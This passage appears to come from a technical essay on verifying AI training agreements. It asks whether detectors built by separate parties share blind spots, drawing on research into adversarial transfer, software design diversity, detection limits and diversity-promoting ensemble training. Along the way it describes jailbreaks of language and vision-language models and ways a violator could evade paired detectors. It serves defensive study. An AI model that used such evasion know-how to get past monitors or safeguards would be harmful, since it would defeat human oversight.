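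Nakkiran also showed how such private errors can arise. He made all-black and all-white images, with black pixels set to −1 and white pixels to +1, added a little noise, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple rule can separate black from white even if every pixel moves by 0.9. But when a large network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, moving the pixels by 0.01 could change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when he stopped training early. Its weakness came from memorising the mislabelled examples, and a network trained on different examples would memorise different ones.

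Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that adversarial examples can also come from faults in a particular model. They added, reasonably, that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, because the attacks he had stripped of useful patterns were the ones that failed to transfer. The remaining disagreement between the two sides was mostly about emphasis.

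Nakkiran's counterexample shows that one detector's failure under attack is not in itself evidence that its partner would fail too, so a tester has to run the same input through both. It doesn't show that verifiers can count on attacks that fool only one detector. Nakkiran had to work to suppress transfer, and the ordinary method, which was designed neither to suppress nor to encourage it, produced a good deal of it. A violator facing two detectors would have no reason to use the method that fools only one.

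### Where the attack enters the model

Transfer also depends on where the attacker intervenes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* contrasts attacks on a model's input, such as pixels or words, which often transfer, with attacks on its internal representation, which seldom do unless the two models' representations are aligned.

The argument starts with two networks. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers, and combines these with weights w into a score:

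f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network computes the same representation in rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the rotated weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same score to every input. If an attacker adds δ to the input, both networks return w · φ(x + δ), so the attack harms them equally and transfer is perfect.

Suppose instead that he adds δ to the representation. The first network's score changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ). Within a budget of ε, his best attack on the first network is a step straight along its weights, δ = εw/|w|. The share of the harm that reaches the second network is then the transfer ratio

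R = w · (Qw) / |w|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q is a random rotation, R has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/H. Half the time the attack pushes the second network's score the wrong way, and the effect shrinks as the representation grows. With H at 4,096, as in several of the language models that the team tested, R is typically about 1/64. The chance that even a tenth of the harm carries over, in either direction, is less than one in 300 million.

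The part of the proof about inputs is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function must make the same mistakes. Real verifiers would compute different functions, and the proof gives no transfer rate for them. The other part depends on the rotation being random, and the researchers concede that real networks differ in more complicated ways. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the experiments.

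The team trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Using between one and seven of these networks as surrogates, they searched for a single alteration that would make the networks classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class, then tested it on new networks. Alterations to the pictures fooled the new networks about as often as the surrogates, or slightly less. Alterations to the internal layers succeeded against the surrogates but mostly failed against the new networks. Those made to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that point. Neither a larger budget nor more surrogates improved transfer.

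The researchers tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to a model in place of words, on eight language models. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model hardly ever worked on another, although results varied a good deal between runs even on the model under attack. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama model, which the researchers made by varying the amount and kind of further training. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

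A question about vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, prompted the new study. Two earlier teams had tried to make images that would jailbreak several of these models, but images that worked on one failed on the others. In the new study, researchers attacked 16 such models with text, developing each attack on two models and testing it on the other 14. A single attack could work every time on some of them and never on others, and there was some sign that models built on the same language model tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

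Their explanation is that each model has an adapter, which translates the picture into numbers its language model can read, and each adapter translates differently. A change to the picture therefore reaches the language model as a change to those numbers. The attacks did transfer when they skipped the adapter and altered the numbers directly, which supports this explanation.

The image result complicates the simple rule because a picture is an input that the attacker fully controls. Transfer seems to have failed because each model processed the picture in its own way before it reached the part the models shared. The goal was also demanding, since one image had to make a model comply with any harmful request. According to the study, other researchers have made images transfer between such models when they aimed at something narrower.

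A violator of an AI agreement would attack from the outside. He can manipulate a chip's power draw, or the code and records he submits, and every detector that reads the same measurement receives the same disguised input. This resembles the attack that altered the ResNet18 pictures, where transfer was high. The failure of internal attacks to transfer would help against an intruder who tampered with one government's detector, since the same tampering would probably not affect the other government's. It helps against the violator only if the verifiers do not share the input he controls.

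### Rates between architectures

Much of the evidence so far comes from old attacks or from networks of one design. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests more than a hundred published attacks under common conditions. Most tests used a single surrogate, ResNet-50, and 1,000 photographs, and let no pixel value change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The targets included convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a series of patches. The table shows the share of altered photographs that succeeded against each target for a basic attack that repeats small steps along the gradient, and for the untargeted and targeted attacks with the highest average success rates.

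| Target | Type | Basic attack | Best untargeted attack | Best targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5% | 98.8% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 33.6% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5% | 90.6% | 41.5% |
| PiT | Transformer | 11.7% | 95.3% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 14.4% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
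| Swin | Transformer | 15.7% | 96.3% | 84.3% |

All three attacks succeeded against ResNet-50 itself at least 99.6% of the time, so these figures are close to transfer rates. They support the claim that transfer depends on the attack, but they should worry anyone who hoped to rely on that dependence. For the same ResNet-50 and ViT, the rate was 7.5% under one attack and 90.6% under another. An inspectorate that tested the pair with the basic attack would have concluded that pairing a transformer with a convolutional network works very well. The difference in architecture reduced transfer under every attack in the table, though only slightly under the most effective one.

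In 2016 a chosen label almost never transferred between ImageNet networks, but the targeted column shows that ten years later it transferred to most of these targets more than three times in four. The benchmark also included five defended models. Under the best targeted attack, four of them gave the chosen label less than 3% of the time, but the fifth gave it 87% of the time. The best untargeted attack succeeded on 61% to 98% of photographs against the same five models, although some of these successes would be mistakes that the models make without any attack.

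In 2022 Mao and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to models unknown to the researchers by sending altered photographs to the object-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack. Averaged over most of these combinations, Google's service missed the right label on 23% of the altered images, Baidu's on 19%, Amazon's on 7% and Alibaba's on 6%. The services returned the attacker's chosen label between 3% and 10% of the time. The services most accurate on unaltered images were not always the hardest to fool.

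Several rules of thumb from laboratory experiments also failed to hold. No surrogate architecture was best overall, and a network of moderate depth could do better than both simpler and deeper ones. This is a good reason to measure transfer for each set of verifiers instead of extrapolating from published experiments.

The low averages describe an attacker who picks his method at random, whom Mao and colleagues call inexperienced. A year later, *StyLess* (2023) reported success rates of 75.6% and 85.2% against Google's service for two stronger attacks that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Part of the rise from 23% comes from a looser measure of success. In *StyLess* an attack had only to change the service's top answer, while Mao and colleagues required every acceptable label to disappear or fall below a confidence threshold. Even so, an attacker who chose his method well did far better than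 the averages suggest, without knowing how Google had built or trained its model.

### The odds of a single attempt

A high transfer rate may still be too low for a cautious attacker. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat by reporting percentages over many inputs. A spy trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system has only one attempt. Even with an 80% chance of success, he risks arrest one time in five, so he needs to know whether his specific disguise will fool that system.

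One study tested whether an attacker can know if an adversarial example will transfer. Using one network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images, then tried them on 100 other networks that differed only in their random starting points. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks. The rate depended heavily on the original image. A few images gave examples that fooled most of the networks, but the majority gave examples that fooled hardly any. In a similar test with small photographs, the average was 36%. The researchers also made matching examples on two surrogate networks that differed only in their random starting points. Leaving out examples that fooled nothing, the two surrogates agreed on the outcome 27% of the time.

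When the targets were random forests instead of the 100 networks trained on digits, the average attack success rate rose from 8% to 74%, even though the forests differ much more from the surrogate. Success against the networks correlated only weakly with success against the forests (0.24).

The argument fits a government hiding a forbidden training run, since one alarm could expose the whole programme. But Katzir and Elovici used examples that lie just across the surrogate's boundary, where a slight difference in the target's boundary decides whether the attack transfers. A violator with a larger budget would push examples well past the surrogate's boundary and could test them against many surrogates instead of one. The best attacks in the 2026 benchmark transfer much more reliably.

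Even a 90% success rate might not be enough for a violator, because a large training run lasts for months. If an agreement required 30 inspections during the run, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, the violator would escape all of them only about 4% of the time. But if the disguise works because both detectors have the same stable blind spot, a violator who passes the first inspection will probably pass the other 29, and his overall chance stays near 90%. The usual transfer experiment tries each altered image only once, so it can't tell these cases apart. A tester would have to run the same disguise past the detectors repeatedly under slightly different conditions.

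## The case for varying what is measured

Engineers who design control systems for aircraft and reactors have studied whether separate teams make separate mistakes, and much of their evidence suggests that teams who solve the same problem from the same information will share faults. On this view, two governments that each train a classifier on the power draw of the same chips should instead pursue signal diversity, because using different evidence matters more than training separate classifiers. Signal diversity means giving the verifiers different physical measurements or other evidence, so that a violation that looks innocent in one may still show up in another.

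### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that cheap programs written by language models have revived it. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

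Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

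The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one would be expected in the million tests. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Around half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked the same case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. That oversight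 caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed every time the second did, but only 16% of the first's failures transferred to the second. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

The programmers were students, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. They also did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs. A second government's classifier will therefore probably help, but nobody can calculate how much just from knowing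 that someone else built it.

### Why separate work can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained such results in 1985 with a model that Littlewood and colleagues set out. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, defined as the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. For a verifier, x is a violation and failing means missing it. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both miss a given x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the violations that might occur, this is

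E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value independence would give. The second, the variance of the difficulty, is never negative, and it is zero only if every violation is equally hard to catch. So even teams that have never met will tend to miss the same violations whenever some are harder to catch than others.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. By the definition of covariance, the joint miss rate is then

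E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if violations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of easy violations and 18% of hard ones, and half of all violations are hard for it. It misses 10% on average, so two such detectors would both miss 1% if they were independent. If the same violations are hard for both, the joint miss rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 1.64%. If the violations that are hard for one are easy for the other, the joint rate is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. The table also includes the case where the two difficulties are unrelated.

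| Which violations are hard | Average joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if the attacker picks the kind of violation |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones for both detectors | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| Unrelated for the two detectors | 1% | 3.24% |
| Opposite ones for the two detectors | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If a violation's difficulty for one detector is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the average rate at which both miss is exactly what independence predicts, but a quarter of the violations are still hard for both. An attacker who uses only those gets past both detectors 3.24% of the time (0.18²), the same rate as if the detectors had identical weaknesses. Zero covariance between the difficulties is therefore good enough when violations are accidental, but an inspector facing a deliberate violator needs there to be no violations that are hard for both detectors.

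Even 3.24% is too low for an attacker who can search private copies of both detectors. That figure applies to an attacker who knows which kinds of violation are hard to detect, but not which particular violations these two detectors miss.

Shared difficulty also does more harm when the hard cases are rare. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, programs always succeed on 99% of inputs and often fail on the rest. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.0034% of the time. These programs are much like a detector that catches almost all ordinary violations but often misses a few clever ones.

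Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and they insist that the dependence must be measured. They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different, since if it is poor enough, the pair can perform worse than two copies of the better method.

Coordinating two teams can sometimes make their difficulties differ more than keeping the teams apart does. *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) describes a manager who waits for one team to choose an approach and then orders the other team to take the alternative. The second team's work then depends on the first's, but this dependence can reduce joint failures. Two governments that develop their detectors in mutual secrecy may both settle on power draw because it is the easiest thing to measure. Agreeing first on who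 will measure what would avoid this, though they would give up some secrecy.

### When someone chooses the attacks

These models came from work on accidents, and many security specialists doubt that probability applies to an attacker who acts deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that even when an attack is deliberate, the defender is uncertain who will attack, when and how. They treat probability as strength of belief, so they can apply it to events that happen only once. They concede that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, which is the case that matters for a treaty. But they argue that even with rough numbers, the mathematics can show which of two designs is better, or which quantity an inspector most needs to know.

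They apply the covariance formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for hostile activity. Someone who buys the two highest-ranked detectors may get a worse pair than someone who accepts a slightly weaker second detector that misses different attacks. To find the better pair, they recommend measuring each detector's miss rate separately for each type of attack. If the misses are independent within a type, the joint miss rate for that type is the product of the two rates. Otherwise, the joint rate is still no higher than the lower of the two, because every attack that both detectors miss is also one that the better detector misses.

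The figures below are invented, but they show why an average over types can mislead.

| Kind of disguise | Share of attempts | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent within the kind | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is good at catching it | 45% | 5% | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| B is good at catching it | 45% | 60% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Neither is good at catching it | 10% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
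| Average | | 33% | 33% | 4.3% | 8.5% |

Even at the upper limit of 8.5%, the pair is much better than either detector alone, which misses a third. But attackers control the mix of attacks shown in the second column, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A violator who discovers the disguise that neither detector handles well will use only that one. His chance of evading both is then 16% if the misses are independent within that kind, and it could be as high as 40% if they tend to coincide.

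Littlewood and Strigini also complain that designers use the word "independent" too freely. Some mean that different teams built two layers of defence, and others mean that breaking one layer does not help an attacker break the other. Neither meaning implies that the layers' failures are statistically independent. Any influence the layers still share, even merely receiving the same inputs, tends to make their failures coincide.

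Littlewood and Strigini consider it better than independence for each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others, which they call tailored diversity. Whether a particular difference helps depends on the threat. The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses, are in different parts of the world, so a flood or a fire will not disable them all. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one, but an attacker who finds a flaw present in all of them needs hardly more work than for one. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, similarly conclude that using a different encryption key on each redundant communication channel can make an attack much harder but does not fix a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

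### A limit set by the signal

Two classifiers of the same signal share one weakness that no amount of skill can remove, because neither can use information that the signal does not contain. We can state the limit exactly. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the signal when the work is honest, and P₁ its distribution when the work is a disguised violation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any set of signals A:

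TV = max over A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|.

It is 0 if honest and disguised work produce the same signals equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same signal.

1. A classifier raises an alarm on some signals and not on others. Call the set of signals that raise an alarm A.
2. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), and its detection rate is P₁(A).
3. By definition, P₁(A) − P₀(A) cannot exceed TV for any set, including this one.
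4. The detection rate is therefore at most the false-alarm rate plus TV.

Several classifiers combined by a voting rule also either raise an alarm on a given signal or do not, so the combination has its own alarm set and the same limit applies. A rule that includes some randomness is an average over such sets, and the limit still holds. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this standard result to monitors of software agents, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to programs that try to recognise AI-written text.

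Suppose a violator disguises his training run well enough to bring the distance down to 0.3. If inspectors tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest work, they can catch at most 31% of such runs. The limit is the same for one government with one classifier as for ten governments with one each, provided that 1% is the false-alarm rate of the whole group. To catch half of the disguised runs, inspectors would have to accept false alarms on at least 20% of honest work.

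Even 31% may be optimistic. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematical study of detection, states the classical result that the lowest possible sum of a test's miss rate and false-alarm rate is exactly 1 − TV, here 0.7. But the test that achieves this sum may raise far more false alarms than an inspector could accept. If the signal is a single number that follows a bell curve, and the violation only shifts the curve, then at a distance of 0.3 that test catches 65% of violations with a 35% false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best test catches only about 6%.

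This limit does not explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers. People can still read the altered digits, so the information is there and the classifiers fail to use it. Likewise, if a disguised training run leaves many traces in its power draw, a second classifier may catch it by using traces that the first does not use. The argument for measuring a different signal becomes strong only when the disguise leaves few traces in the power draw. The mathematics does not determine how close a violator could bring the two distributions while still completing the run, which depends on the chips and workloads.

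Inspectors can sometimes raise the limit by watching the same signal for longer. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows with the number of independent samples. Its method implies that 100 independent readings, each with a distance of 0.3, have a joint distance of at least 0.97. But readings of a single disguised run may be far from independent. If 30% of disguised runs look odd throughout and the other 70% look honest throughout, the distance stays at 0.3 however long the inspectors watch.

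### What a second signal can add

Suppose the inspectors get a second signal that also has a distance of 0.3 and is conditionally independent of the first. Among honest runs, one reading then gives no information about the other, and the same is true among disguised runs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives a general rule that puts the joint distance between 0.3 and 0.6.

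A further argument lowers the upper end. The total variation distance is also the smallest share of mismatched signals that any pairing of disguised runs with honest ones can achieve. If the distance is 0.3 for each signal, each can agree in 70% of pairs. If the signals are independent, both can agree in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of pairs. The joint distance is therefore at most 0.51, and the ceiling on detection at 1% false alarms rises from 31% with one signal to 52% with both.

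| Evidence available | Largest possible distance | Highest possible detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms for shifted bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, any number of classifiers | 0.3 | 31% | 6% |
| Two conditionally independent signals | 0.51 | 52% | 11% |

The second signal nearly doubles detection in the bell-curve case, which no further classifier of the first signal could have done. Yet 11% is still poor, so adding a few different signals does not make up for each one being weak. Even with the most favourable distributions, 90% detection would require at least seven such signals. An inspector would do better to look for one measurement that the violator cannot easily disguise than to collect many weak ones.

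Each new measurement also creates a risk to confidentiality that a new classifier of existing data does not. Gashi and colleagues note that extra channels can make a system safer against failures but also give spies more places to read its secrets, since breaking into any one channel may be enough. A data-centre operator who worries about trade secrets will object to every additional sensor for the same reason.

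### Sensors that respond to the same cause

The calculation for two signals assumes conditional independence, which reliability engineers also doubt. They call safeguards functionally diverse if they differ in their inputs and principles of action, such as aircraft instruments that estimate speed in different physical ways. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, conclude that claims of independence for such systems "seem rather unrealistic" and that their failures are more likely to be positively correlated. In their 2001 review, they explain that different sensors are a good defence against a sensor breaking, but the people who write the software for each sensor may still find the same situations difficult.

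There is also a physical objection for a treaty, because a chip's own activity counters and an external power probe both respond to the same computation. A violator who alters the computation therefore alters both readings. In the extreme case, if a chip's temperature depended only on its power draw, apart from random noise, adding a thermometer to a power meter would not change the total variation distance. The thermometer would still be useful if someone tampered with the meter, but it would not help expose a workload whose power draw already looked compliant.

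Dependence between signals can also help the inspector. Honest work may produce a regular relation between two measurements, and a violator who makes each measurement look normal may still get the relation wrong. The joint distance can then exceed 0.51, and in principle it could reach 1 even if each signal alone revealed nothing. One verifier has to see both signals together to use this evidence, so two governments that each keep a sensor and share only their verdicts would lose it.

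### Shared definitions

Verifiers that use different evidence may still interpret it by the same rules. In *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, the Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of someone who uses several alarm clocks with different power sources. A power cut will not silence them all, but none will wake him in the morning if he sets them all for 7 pm instead of 7 am.

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a real case of this kind. His software compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted seven types of discrepancy. To guard against errors, it computed every count twice. One program worked directly from the catalogue files, and the other, written in a different language, queried a database of over two million statements built from them. The software would report an error if any pair of counts differed.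 On the run whose figures Rovai published, all seven pairs agreed, but three of the counts were wrong.

The worst error was in the count of objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both programs counted 932, but Rovai now considers 220 correct. Both had imported the same short list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". Some of those other codes record events such as docking. For example, one catalogue ends its entry for the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, while the other records its landing. The programs counted this as a contradiction, although both catalogues were right. In Rovai's words, "the diversity was in the wrong place", because the programs used different methods of counting but the same definition of what to count.

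The second count was wrong for a different reason. The software had never downloaded an additional catalogue file, so both programs reported 900 missing objects when the right number was 622. More careful definitions would not have helped, because both programs lacked the same evidence.

Rovai found the errors by returning to the catalogue's documentation. His first correction reduced the 932 to 261, but it misread two more codes, and three new checks he had designed to prevent a repetition did not flag the mistake. He caught it only by reading the definitions line by line and consulting a file of the objects' later histories. This single incident in one piece of software gives no estimate of how often such failures occur. However, when he had language models write 75 supposedly independent checks, 72 reproduced the original error.

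Detectors of AI training could share definitions in the same way. Two governments might attach different sensors to the same test chips and label the recordings with one agreed list of which workloads count as training. If the list puts a forbidden workload in the wrong category, both detectors will learn to pass it, and comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake. Rovai proposes listing everything that two checks have in common and testing each item against an outside source. For a treaty, people who did not write the labels would compare them with the code that ran.

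## Can classifiers be trained to fail differently?

An inspectorate that cannot add sensors may have to make do with several classifiers of one signal. Ordinary training does nothing to make their weaknesses differ. Since 2019, several research teams have instead trained classifiers together as an ensemble and added a penalty for being alike. In most of these methods, training minimises

(average loss of the sub-models) + λ × (a measure of their similarity),

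where a larger λ gives up more accuracy for diversity. The methods differ mainly in what they measure, because two models can be unlike in many ways and still miss the same inputs.

### Comparing predictions and gradients

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, compared the probabilities that an ensemble's sub-models give to wrong labels. Three sub-models may all give "dog" a probability of 90% for a photograph, yet divide the other 10% differently among "cat", "horse" and other labels. An attack has to make a wrong label the most probable. If each sub-model ranks a different wrong label second, a single change to the photograph is less likely to make the same wrong label the most probable in all of them.

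Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each sub-model's probabilities for the wrong labels and scales them into a list with a norm of 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM),

which is the squared volume that the lists span. It is 0 if two lists are identical and 1 if all of them are perpendicular. For example, if one sub-model gives cat 8% and horse 2% while another gives cat 2% and horse 8%, D is about 0.78. Training then minimises

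(sum of the sub-models' losses) − α H − β log D,

where α and β are weights and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which grows as the probability spreads over more labels. Pang and colleagues proved that training needs the entropy term. Without it, the best solution gives the right label a probability of 1, and the wrong labels have nothing left to divide.

ADP cannot work for a detector that outputs only "compliant" or "violation". Such a detector has only one wrong label, so every list is the number 1 and D is always zero. In general, an ensemble of K sub-models needs at least K + 1 labels. ADP might suit classifiers that identify the type of workload, since it would make two of them less likely to give a disguised run the same wrong label.

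Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared gradients instead. They penalised the cosine between the sub-models' loss gradients, the quantity that governs transfer between linear classifiers. If g_a is the gradient of sub-model a, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of sub-models. This is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine in the ensemble, so training puts the most pressure on the most similar pair. It works for any number of labels, including two.

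To test GAL, Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five small image classifiers (ResNet-20s) on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They generated attacks using a separately trained ensemble of the same design, changing each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most effective attack reduced an ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 8.6% and the GAL ensemble's to 50%. GAL also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 88.9% to 84.0%. When they tripled the limit on pixel changes, the GAL ensemble's accuracy under attack fell to 11.7%.

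### Training each model on the others' weaknesses

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that models trained on the same data tend to learn the same useful but fragile features. The method extracts these features from each sub-model and trains the others not to be misled by them.

1. Take two training photographs, say a cat x and a ship s.
2. Alter the ship slightly until one of sub-model j's internal layers responds to it almost as it responds to the cat. People still see a ship.
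3. Train the other sub-models to label the altered photograph "ship".
4. Give every sub-model a turn as j, so that each one learns from photographs altered to mislead the others.

In symbols, let h_j(z) be the layer's response to an input z. The altered photograph z_j is the one that minimises

|h_j(z) − h_j(x)|², with no pixel of z more than ε from the same pixel of s.

Each sub-model i then minimises the sum, over every other sub-model j, of its own loss on z_j with the ship's label.

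This resembles adversarial training, except that adversarial training uses attacks on the model itself, which pushes the model to give up fragile features altogether. In tests by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of a three-model ensemble on unaltered photographs to 77.2%. Under DVERGE, a sub-model can keep relying on fragile features as long as the other sub-models don't rely on the same ones.

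Yang and colleagues then measured transfer for three methods under the same conditions. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and picked 1,000 test photographs that all the sub-models labelled correctly. They altered these photographs to fool one sub-model, changing each pixel by at most 0.03, and tested whether they also fooled the other two.

| Training method | Successful attacks that also fool another sub-model | Ensemble accuracy on unaltered photographs | Training time |
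|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% | 92.8% | 2 hours |
| GAL | above 80% for one pair | 88.3% | 7.5 hours |
| DVERGE | 3–6% | 91.3% | 10.5 hours |

An ordinary ensemble took an hour to train and had an error rate of 6.1%. DVERGE raised the error rate to 8.7%, which for a verifier would mean more false alarms, more missed violations or both. But with DVERGE, a second sub-model would catch at least 94% of the inputs that evaded the first. With ADP, it would catch only 30% to 40%. Yang and colleagues also cite a later re-evaluation in which ADP and similar ensembles were still easy to fool.

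Not every DVERGE ensemble had such low rates. When the team trained five sub-models with the setting that had worked best for three, 79% of the attacks on one sub-model also fooled another, and 48% of the attacks on that second sub-model fooled the first.

Attackers also did better when they knew the training method. At the same budget, the three-model ensemble kept 51% accuracy against attacks built on ordinary ensembles, but only 24% against attacks built on other DVERGE ensembles. An attacker with full access to all three sub-models reduced accuracy to about 2%. An ensemble can therefore block nearly all attacks that target one sub-model at a time and still be easy to fool with an attack that targets all of them together.

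### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

GAL's poor result on transfer is surprising, since it penalises the cosine that predicts transfer for small steps. *TRS* (2021), named after its method, Transferability Reduced Smooth training, offers an explanation. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but an attack moves away from that point. If the slope changes quickly, two gradients that start out perpendicular may soon point the same way.

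How quickly the slope can change depends on the model's smoothness. A model is β-smooth if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

|g(x₁) − g(x₂)| ≤ β |x₁ − x₂|.

The gradient can therefore change by at most βε over an attack of size ε. Suppose the gradient's norm is 2 and ε is 0.5. If β is 0.4, the gradient can change by only 0.2, which turns it by less than 6 degrees. If β is 10, it can change by 5, which is enough to reverse it.

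*TRS* accordingly penalises each pair of sub-models, A and B, by

λ₁ |cos(g_A, g_B)| + λ₂ max (|g_A(z)| + |g_B(z)|),

where the maximum is over all inputs z close to the training example. The second term keeps the gradients short throughout that neighbourhood, which in practice makes the models smoother. The absolute value in the first term corrects what the TRS team considers a flaw in GAL. For two models, GAL is lowest when the cosine is −1, so that any small change that hurts one model helps the other. The team calls such models contradictory rather than diverse. Two good detectors could not reach that point anyway, because whatever turns honest work into a real violation should raise both their scores.

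To check that both terms matter, the team trained an ensemble with the cosine term alone. A strong attack with full access to this ensemble and a budget of 0.01 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The ensemble trained with both terms kept 50.5% accuracy at that budget, and DVERGE kept 37.1%. At a budget of 0.02, these figures fell to 15.1% and 10.5%.

*TRS* also proves a limit on transfer. For an attack of size at most ε that aims at a particular wrong label, the probability of fooling both models is at most

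(ξ_A + ξ_B) / [ℓ − εG(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²],

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_A and ξ_B are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has on the attacker's label before the attack, G is the largest norm of either gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients on any input. The square root comes from geometry. If the gradients are at an angle θ, the attacker's best compromise is the direction halfway between them, so his step is at least θ/2 away from one of the two, and cos(θ/2) equals √((1 + cos θ)/2).

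The table works out the limit for invented values: ξ_A and ξ_B of 0.05, ℓ of 4, G of 2 and ε of 0.5.

| Smoothness β | Limit with identical gradients (S = 1) | Limit with perpendicular gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 8 | no limit | 34% |

In this example, smoothness matters much more than the angle between the gradients. If the two models are exact copies, fooling both is the same as fooling one, so the limit in the first column also applies to an attack on a single model. Much of the guarantee therefore comes from making each model hard to fool, and perpendicular gradients tighten it only moderately. When the team varied the two penalties, the smoothness term also contributed slightly more in practice. An inspectorate would struggle to compute the limit for its own verifiers because β, G and S are worst cases over every possible input.

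### Robust models can be more alike

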